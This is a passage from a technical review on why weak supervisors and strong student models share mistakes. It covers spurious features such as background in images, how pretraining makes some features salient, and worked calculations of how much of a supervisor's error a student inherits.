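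The format of the question also affects how many failures the models share. On the multiple-choice version of GPQA Diamond, Chen found no question among 130 that all 52 models missed. When the models answered without options, there were 10 questions out of 79 that every model missed. Lucky guesses can explain much of the difference. If 52 models all lacked the answer and guessed independently among four options, the probability that none would choose correctly is less than one in a million. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide gaps that all the models share, even while tempting wrong options exaggerate how much the models agree.

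Numerical answers have a different problem, because noise in the ground truth can itself make models' errors correlate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because only the outcome would vary. The resume ratings have the same problem, since any oddity in the human rating enters both models' errors. High correlations on such tasks are therefore weak evidence of a common bias.

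The way researchers run a test can also make errors occur together. Ali found no detectable tendency for a model to get particular questions wrong together when it answers them independently. The tendency appears when all questions in one run share a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the pattern that remained after correcting for answer-letter preferences was only marginally significant, and Ali traced it to two pairs of near-duplicate models and one small model. These results give little support to the idea that models in general fail on the same clusters of questions because they lack the same knowledge.

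Researchers can sometimes identify the shared mistake. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) examines language models' estimates of regression coefficients, which describe how an outcome changes with each variable. Across 34 coefficients, the errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini 3 models had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. Part of the overlap followed the difference between a variable's overall association with the outcome and its effect when the other variables are held fixed. Removing that component lowered the correlations on real datasets with overlapping variables, but the correlations persisted on a randomized test. Confusing an overall association with a separate effect resembles labeling a camel on grass as a cow much more than failing a merely hard question does. The study does not establish whether the models learned this error in pretraining.

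### Copying and post-training

A model can also inherit mistakes directly from another model through distillation, in which a developer trains it on the other model's outputs and it may learn the errors along with the correct answers. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs from the same developer, which guards against distillation within a company but not between companies. Undisclosed copying would be a natural explanation for a pair like text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3. It is a less plausible explanation for above-chance agreement in all 60,726 pairs on Hugging Face, though widespread training on the outputs of a few popular models could raise average agreement.

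The comparison of base and instruction-tuned models gives some evidence that shared post-training (the training that follows pretraining) leads to shared mistakes. In the Falcon comparison, base transformers from different developers had a CAPA of only 0.02 to 0.04, while their instruction-tuned versions had about 0.16. If pretraining data were the main source of shared errors, one might expect most of the overlap to be present already in the base models. But CAPA understates the similarity of unsure models, so the base models may share more mistakes than their low scores indicate. A better test would repeat the comparison with error consistency, which ignores confidence. It would need to keep the questions fixed and compare each base model with its own instruction-tuned version.

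### Changing the training on purpose

The most direct evidence about what causes shared mistakes comes from image models, which need little enough compute that researchers can train them in different ways. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 models on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. They measured the share of images that only one model in a pair classified correctly, which rises as errors overlap less. The main comparison included only models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so differences in overall accuracy could not produce the result.

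They began with a common image model, ResNet-50, and compared it with increasingly different ones:

1. the same model trained from new random weights;
2. the same architecture with different training settings, such as the learning rate;
3. a different architecture;
4. a different training objective on the same data;
5. a different, large-scale training dataset.

Errors overlapped less at each step. The test images and labels were the same throughout, so hard images and faulty labels cannot easily explain the trend. The models trained on different data also had different strengths. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, did better on human-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. The researchers suspect that this difference arose because CLIP's data was collected independently.

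The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of data. The pairs that overlapped least tended to differ in both dataset and objective, and the researchers used some already trained models instead of training all of them under matched conditions. The results still favor a real effect of training over an explanation based only on the test. They are also consistent with Neyshabur and colleagues' finding that image models with the same pretrained weights make similar mistakes.

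But models can make the same mistakes without sharing weights. *Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2019) found that separately trained networks learned the examples in a dataset in a similar order. The similarity was strongest within one architecture, but networks with different architectures also learned the same examples first, and the more powerful network could then go on to learn more. If two networks follow the same order and the weaker one stops earlier, it will also make most of the stronger one's mistakes.

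This result also makes it harder to treat difficulty as a rival explanation. Hacohen and colleagues made the common order disappear with certain synthetic datasets, and they found that other learning methods may follow a different order on the same data. How hard an example is therefore depends on the kind of learner and the data it is trained on, and two models that share both will find the same examples hard. Statistical controls for difficulty may then remove part of the effect of shared training.

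If a strong student's errors were a subset of its supervisor's, the pseudolabels would offer almost no correction, because the supervisor would be wrong wherever the student would be wrong on its own. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite earlier work in which accurate image models rarely failed where less accurate ones succeeded. Their own results show that different training can break this pattern. They combined the predictions of a model with 82.9% accuracy with those of several others, none above 77.4%, and reached up to 86.7%. The weaker models must have had useful information that the stronger one lacked. However, combining predictions is easier than training on pseudolabels, because the stronger model's own answers remain available.

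A comparable experiment on language models would train several models from scratch, vary the overlap in their data while holding the design and amount of training fixed, and compare their mistakes on questions with carefully checked answers. *Double Trouble* (2026) covers part of this but does not compare errors. It reports that adding a second language to a model's pretraining changed its internal representations of English by more than a new random seed typically does. The change remained when researchers matched the amount of English text or the total training.

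On present evidence, shared training data causes some of the shared mistakes in image models and probably in language models too. Tempting wrong options and faulty answer keys probably account for much of the agreement between unrelated language models and for part of its rise with accuracy, but not for the extra agreement within families. Copying is the best explanation for the near-identical pairs. Similar post-training may add to the overlap, but existing comparisons do not separate its effect from that of confidence. None of the language-model studies justifies attributing all of a correlation of, say, 0.5 to pretraining, so a high correlation between a supervisor and a student is a reason to look for a shared spurious feature but does not prove that one exists.

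## How pretraining makes the same feature salient to both models

A supervisor and a student could both come to rely on grass in two steps. Pretraining gives both models an internal representation in which grass stands out, and fine-tuning then builds on the features that stand out. Researchers understand the fine-tuning step fairly well, at least in simple networks. The pretraining step is harder to predict, because pretraining can also make the animal stand out.

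### Why fine-tuning learns some features first

Suppose fine-tuning adjusts only a model's final layer and leaves its pretrained layers fixed. For each photograph, the final layer receives one number for the background and one for the animal, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. A positive total means "cow" and a negative total means "camel". Suppose also that pretraining encodes the background strongly, as +3 for grass and −3 for sand, and the animal weakly, as +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. In the training photographs, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so either number alone predicts the label perfectly.

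Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error times the number that the weight multiplies. If both weights start at zero, the background's weight grows three times as fast as the animal's. It also multiplies a number three times as large, so the background contributes nine times as much to the total. When the model outputs +1 for every cow in the training set, 0.9 of that comes from the grass and 0.1 from the animal. For a camel on grass, the total is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the model classifies it as a cow. The model relies more on the background only because pretraining encoded it on a larger scale, not because of the labels.

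Real fine-tuning usually adjusts every layer, which calls for a more general tool. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on one input changes a network's output on another:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here f(x) is the network's output and ∇ is its gradient with respect to the weights. In a very wide network the kernel barely changes during training. The network's outputs over the training set then split into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, each of which the network learns at its own rate. With a squared-error loss, the error in pattern i after training for a time t is:

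remaining error = initial error × e^(−ηλᵢt)

Here η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) shows that in a linear network the eigenvalue is the average squared value of the data along the corresponding direction. If background and animal varied independently in the example above, their eigenvalues would be 9 and 1. By the time training had removed 40% of the animal pattern's error, it would have removed 99% of the background pattern's. Gradient descent therefore fits a direction faster the more the representation varies along it.

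Common features also have an advantage. Lim and colleagues model the training data as clusters, such as cows on grass or camels on grass, and find that directions pointing towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. The imbalance remains after training. In their simplest case, where the cluster centers are at right angles and have length 1, the final weight on a cluster's direction is p / (s + p), where p is the cluster's share of the data and s is the variance within clusters. If a typical group makes up 47.5% of the photographs and a minority group 2.5%, their weights are 0.49 and 0.05 when s = 0.5, but 1.00 and 0.96 when s = 0.001. The minority group therefore loses influence when photographs within a group vary a lot, as real photographs do. Longer training does not correct this, because these weights already minimize the loss.

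The theory covers linear networks, but Lim and colleagues found similar behavior in small nonlinear ones. On Waterbirds, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues depended on the background. In a digit-recognition task with a misleading patch in the corner, enlarging the patch increased its "availability", their measure of how closely a label matches the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. But availability does not always predict which feature a network will rely on. One network first learned to classify every bird as a landbird, the more common class. The background had low availability early on, yet the network's final answers closely followed the background.

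### How a spurious feature suppresses the core one

Features can also interfere with each other. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove this for a network with one hidden layer in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The correct label is the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs that are each +1 or −1, so it is positive when they differ and negative when they match. Neither input predicts the label by itself, so the network has to learn the combination. A third, spurious input equals the label in all but a small share of the examples.

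The network learns the spurious input first, and its weights on that input grow exponentially. Soon it classifies the majority of examples confidently, and learning slows down. Under the usual classification loss, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability the network gives to the wrong label. The pull is 0.5 for an example at 50%, but only 0.01 for one that the network classifies correctly with 99% confidence. The majority examples could have taught the network XOR, but by now they hardly affect it. The network is therefore almost always right on the majority and almost always wrong on the minority, even with about as much data as it would need to learn XOR if the spurious input were absent.

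The proof requires the minority share to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When the share is constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR, although it does not forget the spurious feature. Simple arithmetic suggests why it learns XOR. Suppose 5% of examples are in the minority and the network predicts from the spurious input with 99% confidence. Each group's influence on training is roughly its share of examples times the network's error on them, which is 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.01, for the majority and 0.05 × 0.99, or about 0.05, for the minority. The minority examples therefore dominate training and push the network towards the core feature, unless a weak supervisor has mislabeled them by following the background.

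Language models also favor easy features. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports this bias for fine-tuning that uses rewards instead of labels. Its tasks pair a true feature with a spurious one and vary how easily a model can extract each. In one task, the spurious feature is a dash at the start of the text. The true feature is whether the first 11 tokens contain an even number of spaces, which a model can hardly extract.

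### Pretraining can favor either feature

If salience depends on how strongly a model encodes a feature, pretraining should be able to change which feature a model relies on. Lim and colleagues observed this in ResNet-18, a small image model trained to distinguish dogs from cats. In the training set, 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. Without pretraining, the model relied on color. After pretraining on ImageNet, it relied more on the animal, and the true label had higher availability than color throughout fine-tuning. They attribute this to the model already encoding the difference between dogs and cats, since ImageNet contains both.

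The same pretraining did not help enough on two other datasets. On Waterbirds, the ImageNet-pretrained model recognized 93% of waterbirds on water but only 47% of those on land. It also favored a shortcut on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which sex is a misleading cue to hair color. ImageNet contains many bird species, so having the relevant animals in the pretraining data is evidently not enough. The model's representation may still vary more with the background than with whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird.

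How often a feature appears in pretraining also affects whether a model relies on a spurious correlation after fine-tuning. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), models were fine-tuned to count a particular token in artificial text, using data that contained a spurious correlation. Models that had seen the token often enough in pretraining avoided the spurious correlation, even though pretraining had not taught them to count that token.

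The pretraining objective may also provide some protection. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues that masked-language pretraining, in which a model predicts randomly hidden words, makes the model less likely to rely on a simple spurious feature. A plausible reason is that when the misleading word is hidden, the model has to predict it from the rest of the sentence, and so learns to encode subtler information that fine-tuning can later use.

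A supervisor and a student pretrained on the same data could still treat a feature differently after fine-tuning. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, 2026) analyzes a simple type of linear network and identifies four regimes, which depend on how large the initial weights are in different layers. When the weights in earlier layers start small, the network can both reuse its pretrained features and refine them. With other starting weights, it may do only one of these well.

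### Whether fine-tuning removes an existing shortcut

In the simplified model above, a weight changes only when the number it multiplies is not zero. *LEVI* (2024) uses this fact to show that a pretrained shortcut survives fine-tuning on data that does not contain the shortcut's feature. If a model associates snow with wolves and none of the fine-tuning photographs contain snow, fine-tuning leaves that association unchanged, and it can affect the model's predictions on later pictures with snow. The fine-tuning data can also add a new shortcut.

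Training is even less likely to remove the feature when it is present and still predicts the labels. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied chest X-rays, which often have text such as a hospital code printed in a corner. Their image model had been pretrained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. In 123 of 200 X-rays, one of its attention heads, components that each weight some parts of an image more than others, gave the top-left corner more than twice as much weight as the center. After the researchers fine-tuned every layer for diagnosis, the head still did so in 121 of those 123 images. They suggest that the text helps to predict disease within the training data, so the training loss does not penalize its use.

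These figures describe one attention head, and the diagnosis may not depend on that head. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled it in a separate fine-tuned classifier, 5% of the predictions changed, and the changes were about equally common whether or not the head had favored the corner. Disabling two more heads along with it also revealed no difference. They conclude that other components carry the same information, but a classifier that hardly uses the text would give the same result. When they erased the text from the images, the head gave more weight to the lungs. A better test of reliance would check whether erasing the text changes the diagnosis.

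In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) partially fine-tuned RETFound, a model pretrained on retinal photographs, to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that becomes more common with age. Sharma then measured how strongly the model's glaucoma score correlated with age among eyes without the disease. A high correlation suggests that the model treats older eyes as diseased.

Fine-tuning strengthened an age shortcut on PAPILA but mostly improved disease detection on ODIR-5K. In PAPILA, which has 420 eyes, the healthy people are younger than the patients. Fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50 in three runs, while overall performance barely changed. In ODIR-5K, which has 6,713 eyes and only a weak link between age and glaucoma, the correlation rose from 0.11 to about 0.15. Performance improved substantially, and the improvement persisted when Sharma compared only people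 of similar age. The datasets differ in both size and the strength of the age link, so the study can't establish which difference explains the results.

Fine-tuning on misleading data can also damage the core feature. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of image models that shared some layers, one on clean data and the other on data with a shortcut. By varying which layers were shared, they estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the loss of accuracy. Early layers mostly made the spurious feature easier to use, and deeper layers mostly lost information about the core feature. The pattern varied considerably between datasets and architectures, so two models may rely on the same spurious feature through different layers.

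### Whether larger models encode the same features

A supervisor and a student might share a preference because capable models represent the world alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that models' representations are becoming more alike. They compare two models by listing each input's nearest neighbors in both representations and calculating how much the lists overlap. Among 78 image models, those that performed well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. When they compared representations of captions with those of the matching pictures, better language models were also more similar to image models.

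Huh and colleagues give three possible reasons why different models learn similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broad training narrows the options. Larger models are also better able to find the best representation, if there is one. Neural networks also tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that larger models do so more strongly. But this bias towards simplicity could also lead large models to share simple spurious features.

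Convergence on an accurate picture of the world would not remove the association between cows and grass, because that association is real. Huh and colleagues analyze models that learn which observations tend to occur together. Under idealized conditions, the similarity that such a model assigns to two observations approaches, up to a constant:

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

This quantity is positive when a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. If grass appears in 30% of all photographs but in 90% of those with cows, the value is log 3, or about 1.1. A perfect model of these statistics would represent cows and grass as closely related. Huh and colleagues therefore expect larger models to reproduce the biases in their data more accurately and exaggerate them less, but not to eliminate them.

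Later work has weakened the evidence for overall convergence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two ways in which size alone can inflate similarity. Wider models describe each input with more numbers, and when there are few inputs, unrelated representations can then score as similar on some standard measures. Deeper models have more layers, which makes a high score by chance more likely because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. They corrected for both by shuffling which image went with which caption and counting only the similarity above the shuffled level. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one overall measure but stayed at about 0.85 on the nearest-neighbor measure.

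*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* disputes the conclusion that models converge only in local neighborhoods. The paper connects all the inputs in each representation with the shortest possible set of links, then compares which inputs are linked. More capable models also agreed more on these links, even though the links span the whole dataset. The trend flattened when the lengths of the links had to match too. Models therefore seem to converge on which inputs are related but much less on how far apart they are. Shi and colleagues describe the original hypothesis as a strong claim resting on a weak criterion, since neighbor overlap requires much less agreement than a common representation would. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are converging to.

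In the kernel analysis, how fast a model learns a feature depends on how much its representation varies along that feature, and so on the distances between examples, not just on which examples are neighbors. Two models could have the same photographs as neighbors and still learn grass at very different speeds. So even strong evidence that neighborhoods converge would be only indirect evidence that the same feature is salient to both models.

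The agreement is also limited. When Huh and colleagues compared language and image models, the overlap between the models' lists of neighbors reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which is fewer than two shared neighbors in lists of ten. Chance would produce an overlap of about 0.01 with the 1,024 image-caption pairs that Gröger and colleagues used, so the similarity is real but far from complete. A supervisor and a student pretrained on the same kind of data probably have more in common than a language model and an image model do.

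Muhumuza and Kalenzi searched two other vision transformers for a head that favors the printed corner of an X-ray and found one in each. These heads favored the corner in 88% and 80% of the images, compared with 62% for the original model. This suggests that corner text is easy for models of this type to pick up, but the three models have related architectures, so it isn't evidence that all image models favor the corner.

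### Encoding a feature without preferring it

A model encodes a feature if we can recover it from the model's internal representation, and prefers it if the model's predictions follow that feature when another feature points to a different answer. Sharma measured both for three image models on the retinal datasets, without fine-tuning the models. Sharma trained a simple classifier on each model's representation to predict glaucoma, and a second readout to estimate age. The table gives the share of the variation in age that the second readout explained. The loss is the drop in AUC after Sharma removed the directions for age and sex and retrained the classifier. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one.

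| Dataset | Model | Variation in age explained | Loss of AUC | Correlation of glaucoma score with age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | RETFound | 65% | 0.057 | 0.26 |
| PAPILA | DINOv2 | 34% | 0.090 | 0.30 |
| PAPILA | Dual-IFM | 48% | 0.032 | 0.27 |
| ODIR-5K | RETFound | 18% | 0.022 | 0.11 |
| ODIR-5K | DINOv2 | 11% | 0.008 | 0.07 |
| ODIR-5K | Dual-IFM | 8% | 0.021 | 0.10 |

On PAPILA, DINOv2 encodes age less clearly than the other two models but loses the most performance when age and sex are removed, while on ODIR-5K it loses the least. The amount of age information in a representation is therefore a poor predictor of how much a classifier will depend on that information.

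RETFound and Dual-IFM were trained on retinal photographs and DINOv2 on ordinary ones, and Dual-IFM has a different architecture from the other two. Yet the three models' correlations in the last column are close to one another within each dataset, and about three times higher on PAPILA than on ODIR-5K. Models with quite different pretraining thus acquired a similar preference when classifiers learned from the same biased labels. Age was also easier to recover in PAPILA, so the labels may not explain the whole difference between the datasets. Still, shared pretraining is evidently not necessary for a shared preference, and a supervisor from another developer could teach the student the same shortcut if both models can encode it.

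A model's preference between two features is easiest to test when both predict the training labels equally well. *ROSE* (2022) uses an existing test of this kind for language models. Researchers fine-tune a model on examples where a grammatical feature and a superficial one, such as length, both predict the label, then test it on examples where only the grammatical feature does. A high score means that the model relied on the grammatical feature even though the training labels did not favor it. The same test for cows and camels would use only typical photographs for training and the minority group for testing.

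Such conflict tests can oversimplify, since a model may use both features to different degrees. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) therefore adds images with either the object or a misleading texture weakened. Weakening the texture tests whether a model can still recognize the object, and weakening the object tests whether the texture alone can produce a prediction. The study tests several families of image models this way, including ResNet, vision transformers and DINOv2.

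Models with access to the same kinds of cues can prefer different ones depending on their size. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) examines how language models compare two entities on a numerical property. Every model sometimes followed its own estimates of the two numbers and sometimes surface cues, but larger models chose between the two in a more principled way. This is encouraging for weak-to-strong supervision because the student, as the larger model, may use its knowledge in some cases where its supervisor follows a surface cue. But the larger models also used surface cues at times, so size reduces the overlap between the cues that student and supervisor follow without removing it.

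Burns and colleagues found that a student can encode the truth better than its answers suggest. On a subset of their language tasks, they trained a linear readout of the original student on true labels, and it was 72% accurate. Fine-tuning the student on pseudolabels before training the readout on true labels raised accuracy to 78%, noticeably above that of the student's own answers. Fine-tuning on true labels throughout reached 82%. Training on partly wrong labels therefore made the correct concept easier to read from the student's representation.

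### Changing what is salient

Salience can change after pretraining. Earlier work had shown that a language model trained further to predict the text of online reviews comes to represent sentiment prominently. Burns and colleagues tried this approach on reward modeling, the task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, where their students had recovered little of the gap. Before training the student on pseudolabels, they fine-tuned it to predict the text of conversations from the task. These conversations included both good and bad answers, but the student did not see which answers people had preferred.

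This extra step raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The ceiling model received the same step, so the gain does not simply come from giving the student more training than the ceiling. The supervisor did not receive it, so the step also made the supervisor's and student's training less alike. Burns and colleagues caution that some of the answers may have come from humans or stronger models, and training on them could have helped the student in a way that would not be possible with a truly superhuman model.

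The experiment measured accuracy and did not identify which features became more salient. Training a model to predict text strengthens the features that help with prediction, which need not include the quality of an answer. If long answers differ from short ones in many predictable ways, this training could also make length more salient. A student whose supervisor already favored long answers would then learn that preference more easily.

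## Which of the supervisor's errors reach the student

For a simplified student, a short calculation gives the exact size of the error it inherits from its supervisor. It also shows why a spurious feature does more damage when pretraining has made that feature easy for the student to use.

### Transmitted and filtered error

Let f be the correct output for each input, and let the supervisor's output be g = f + e, where e is its error. Outputs are numbers, such as a score that is positive for cows and negative for camels. The supervisor's mean squared error, or risk, is ‖e‖², the average of e² over all inputs.

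Suppose the student keeps its pretrained features fixed, trains only its final layer, and has unlimited pseudolabels. It can then produce any weighted sum of its features, and training with squared loss finds the weighted sum closest to g. This closest function is the projection of g, written Pg, and the part that the student cannot represent is Qg = g − Pg. The two parts are at right angles, in the sense that their product averages to zero, so their squared sizes add up as in Pythagoras's theorem. The supervisor's error splits in the same way:

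supervisor's risk = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

Here ‖Pe‖² is the transmitted error, which the student learns, and ‖Qe‖² is the filtered error, which the student cannot represent.

The trained student outputs Pg = Pf + Pe. Subtracting the truth f leaves an error of Pe − Qf, and these two pieces are also at right angles, so:

student's risk = A + ‖Pe‖², where A = ‖Qf‖²

A is the risk that the student would have after training on clean labels. Subtracting the student's risk from the supervisor's gives the gain, measured here as a reduction in risk:

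gain = ‖Qe‖² − A

The student therefore beats its supervisor only if the filtered error is larger than A.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved the main result for students that can represent the truth, so that A = 0. The gain then equals the misfit, which is the mean squared difference between the trained student's outputs and the pseudolabels. Nobody needs true labels to measure the misfit. Their theorem also covers students limited to any convex set of functions, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of any two of its members. For these students it gives a bound:

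student's risk ≤ supervisor's risk − misfit

The proof is geometric, with the truth, the supervisor and the student as three points. The student is the point of the convex set nearest to the supervisor, and the truth is also in the set. The angle at the student is at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor. The squared distance between the supervisor and the truth is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

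In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit. If the student can only come within a small risk ε of the truth, their bound has an extra term of order √ε. The general form above, which includes A, comes from Li and Cai, who extended the analysis to any student whose outputs depend linearly on its labels and to several supervisors at once.

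### An example with three features

Let c, s and u be independent features of a photograph, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The animal is c and the background is s, while u is a quirk of the supervisor's representation that the student's representation lacks. The correct output is c, but the supervisor outputs:

g = 0.6c + 0.4s + 0.3u

The supervisor gives the animal too little weight and the background some weight, perhaps because the two went together in its own training data. In the photographs it labels for the student, animal and background are independent. The supervisor's error is −0.4c + 0.4s + 0.3u. Because the features are independent and have variance one, its risk is the sum of the squared coefficients, 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.41.

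A student that represents c and s learns 0.6c + 0.4s. It filters out only u, so its risk is 0.32. A student that represents only c learns 0.6c and has a risk of 0.16. Their gains over the supervisor are 0.09 and 0.25, and each equals the student's misfit. Neither student recovers the missing weight on c, the animal feature, because both can represent c and therefore learn the supervisor's error in it.

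A large misfit is a good sign only if the student can represent the truth. A student that represents the background but not the animal would learn 0.4s. Its misfit is 0.45, higher than that of either student above, but its risk is 1.16, far higher than the supervisor's. Subtracting the misfit from the supervisor's risk would give a predicted student risk of −0.04, which is impossible because risk can't be negative.

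### Why salience matters

A real student trains for a limited time, often with a penalty on large weights, so it may learn only part of each feature. For a student of this kind, Li and Cai show that each feature contributes separately to the risk. If g is the supervisor's weight on a feature, f is the correct weight, and the student keeps a fraction a of the supervisor's weight, then:

student's risk = sum over features of (a × g − f)²

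In ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, the fraction is a = v / (v + p), where p is the penalty strength and v measures how much the student's representation varies along the feature. With p = 1, the student keeps 90% of a feature with v = 9 but 20% of one with v = 0.25.

We now compare two students that both represent c and s and train on the same pseudolabels. Pretraining has made the animal salient to one, which keeps 0.9 of c and 0.2 of s. The background is salient to the other, which keeps 0.5 of c and all of s. Neither keeps any of u. The table also gives each model's accuracy if it answers "cow" for positive outputs and "camel" for negative ones.

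| Model | Output | Risk | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.6c + 0.4s + 0.3u | 0.41 | 75% |
| Student that fully learns c and s | 0.6c + 0.4s | 0.32 | 100% |
| Student that represents only c | 0.6c | 0.16 | 100% |
| Student with a salient animal | 0.54c + 0.08s | 0.22 | 100% |
| Student with a salient background | 0.3c + 0.4s | 0.65 | 50% |

The last two students could represent exactly the same functions, but one has about half the supervisor's risk and the other is considerably worse than the supervisor. The harm therefore comes from learning grass more readily than the animal, not merely from being able to represent grass.

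Incomplete learning can help the student when the supervisor's weight is too large. In an example from Li and Cai, the correct weight is 1, the supervisor's weight is 2, and the student learns half of whatever weight it is given. The student ends up with the correct weight, whereas clean labels would have left it at 0.5. In the cow example, the supervisor gives the animal too little weight, and incomplete learning reduces it further.

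### Why equally accurate supervisors differ in value

Two supervisors that output c + 0.64u and c + 0.64s, where c is the truth and s is the background, each have a risk of 0.41. A student that fully learns c and s, and not u, gets the exact truth from the first supervisor but copies the second's whole error. A supervisor's value therefore depends on the student as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

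Li and Cai construct a similar case in which even the student's clean-label risk is not zero. The supervisors' average error has one component of size 4 and one of size 1, so their risk is 5. The student's clean-label risk A is 2. If the student cannot represent the large component, its risk is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the large component, its risk is 2 + 4 = 6, and training on the pseudolabels makes it worse than its supervisors.

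The overlap among several supervisors' errors does not determine which errors reach the student either. Li and Cai prove that the same overlaps are usually compatible with any student risk from A, where the student filters out all of the supervisors' errors, to A plus the supervisors' combined risk, where it filters out none. The usual way of combining supervisors gives the most weight to those with small errors, which can favor the wrong supervisor. For example, if one supervisor outputs c + 2u, with a risk of 4, and another outputs c + 0.64s, an accuracy-based rule would give almost all the weight to the second. But the first is perfect for a student that cannot represent u, because its error does not reach that student.

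A more accurate supervisor can produce a worse student. Li and Cai calculate the relevant terms for a model from Moniri and Hassani in which both the supervisor and the student use ridge regression. Raising the supervisor's penalty from 0.1 to 1 lowers the supervisor's risk from 0.604 to 0.455 but raises the student's risk from 0.498 to 0.611. The heavier penalty removes noise from the supervisor's outputs but also makes them too small, and the student's penalty shrinks them further.

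How often this happens in practice is unknown. In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when errors had more structure. All their experiments are synthetic and use supervisors built for the purpose.

The distinction also affects how to interpret measures of error overlap such as CAPA, which compare the mistakes that two models already make. Low overlap before training is encouraging because it suggests that the student prefers other features, but the student can still learn the supervisor's mistakes if it represents the feature behind them.

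### What the calculation leaves out

These results assume that the student's outputs depend linearly on its labels, so that training on the average of two sets of pseudolabels gives the average of the two resulting students' outputs. This assumption holds for a final layer trained on fixed features with ridge regression or with gradient descent stopped at a preset time. It fails when fine-tuning changes the features, or when researchers choose a new stopping time or penalty for each set of labels.

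A further limitation is that squared loss does not directly measure classification accuracy. The student that outputs 0.6c + 0.4s has a risk of 0.32 but classifies every photograph correctly, because the animal still outweighs the background. Transmitted error changes a classification only when it is large enough to change the sign of the output. A small difference in the weights can therefore change many classifications if it makes the background outweigh the animal, as it does in the student that outputs 0.3c + 0.4s.

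The formulas also assume that the student starts from zero, whereas a pretrained model may already give useful answers before it sees a pseudolabel. If its starting weight on a feature is h, partial training moves that weight a fraction a of the way to the supervisor's:

weight after training = (1 − a) × h + a × g

If the student starts with the correct weight of 1 on the animal and moves halfway to the supervisor's 0.6, it ends at 0.8, and the animal contributes only 0.04 to its risk. Good pretraining helps here because the student moves only part of the way from its correct starting weight to the supervisor's. But if the student also starts with the supervisor's weight of 0.4 on the background, that weight stays at 0.4 for every value of a. No stopping time or penalty can remove this reliance, because the student's background weight already matches the one used to produce the pseudolabels.

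Correlations between features can also pass the supervisor's errors to the student. If cows usually stand on grass, a student that represents only the animal can still reproduce part of the supervisor's reliance on the background by giving the animal more weight. Liu, Dong and Lei's theory of spurious correlations covers this case and explicitly models the share of minority examples, such as cows that aren't on grass.

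### Filtering through limited training

If a student can represent everything its supervisor uses, projecting the pseudolabels onto the student's features leaves them unchanged, so the student copies the supervisor exactly, including its errors. A large model probably represents most of what a smaller model with similar pretraining does, yet such students often outperform their supervisors. One possible explanation is incomplete training, which several recent theories analyze.

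As in the earlier kernel analysis, the unlearned part of each feature shrinks exponentially, so a student that starts from zero has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−vt) of each feature after time t, with v defined as for ridge regression. In the cow example, suppose that one feature has v = 9 and the other v = 1, and that the student still cannot represent u.

- If the animal has v = 9 and the background v = 1, the student's risk falls to about 0.19 and then rises to 0.32 as it learns the supervisor's use of the background. Stopping early helps.
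- If the background has v = 9 and the animal v = 1, the risk falls steadily towards 0.32 and never goes below it. The student does not overtake its supervisor until it has learned 83% of the supervisor's weight on the animal, and by then it has learned practically all of the background.

Early stopping protects the student only from errors that it learns slowly. A salient spurious feature is among the first things it learns.

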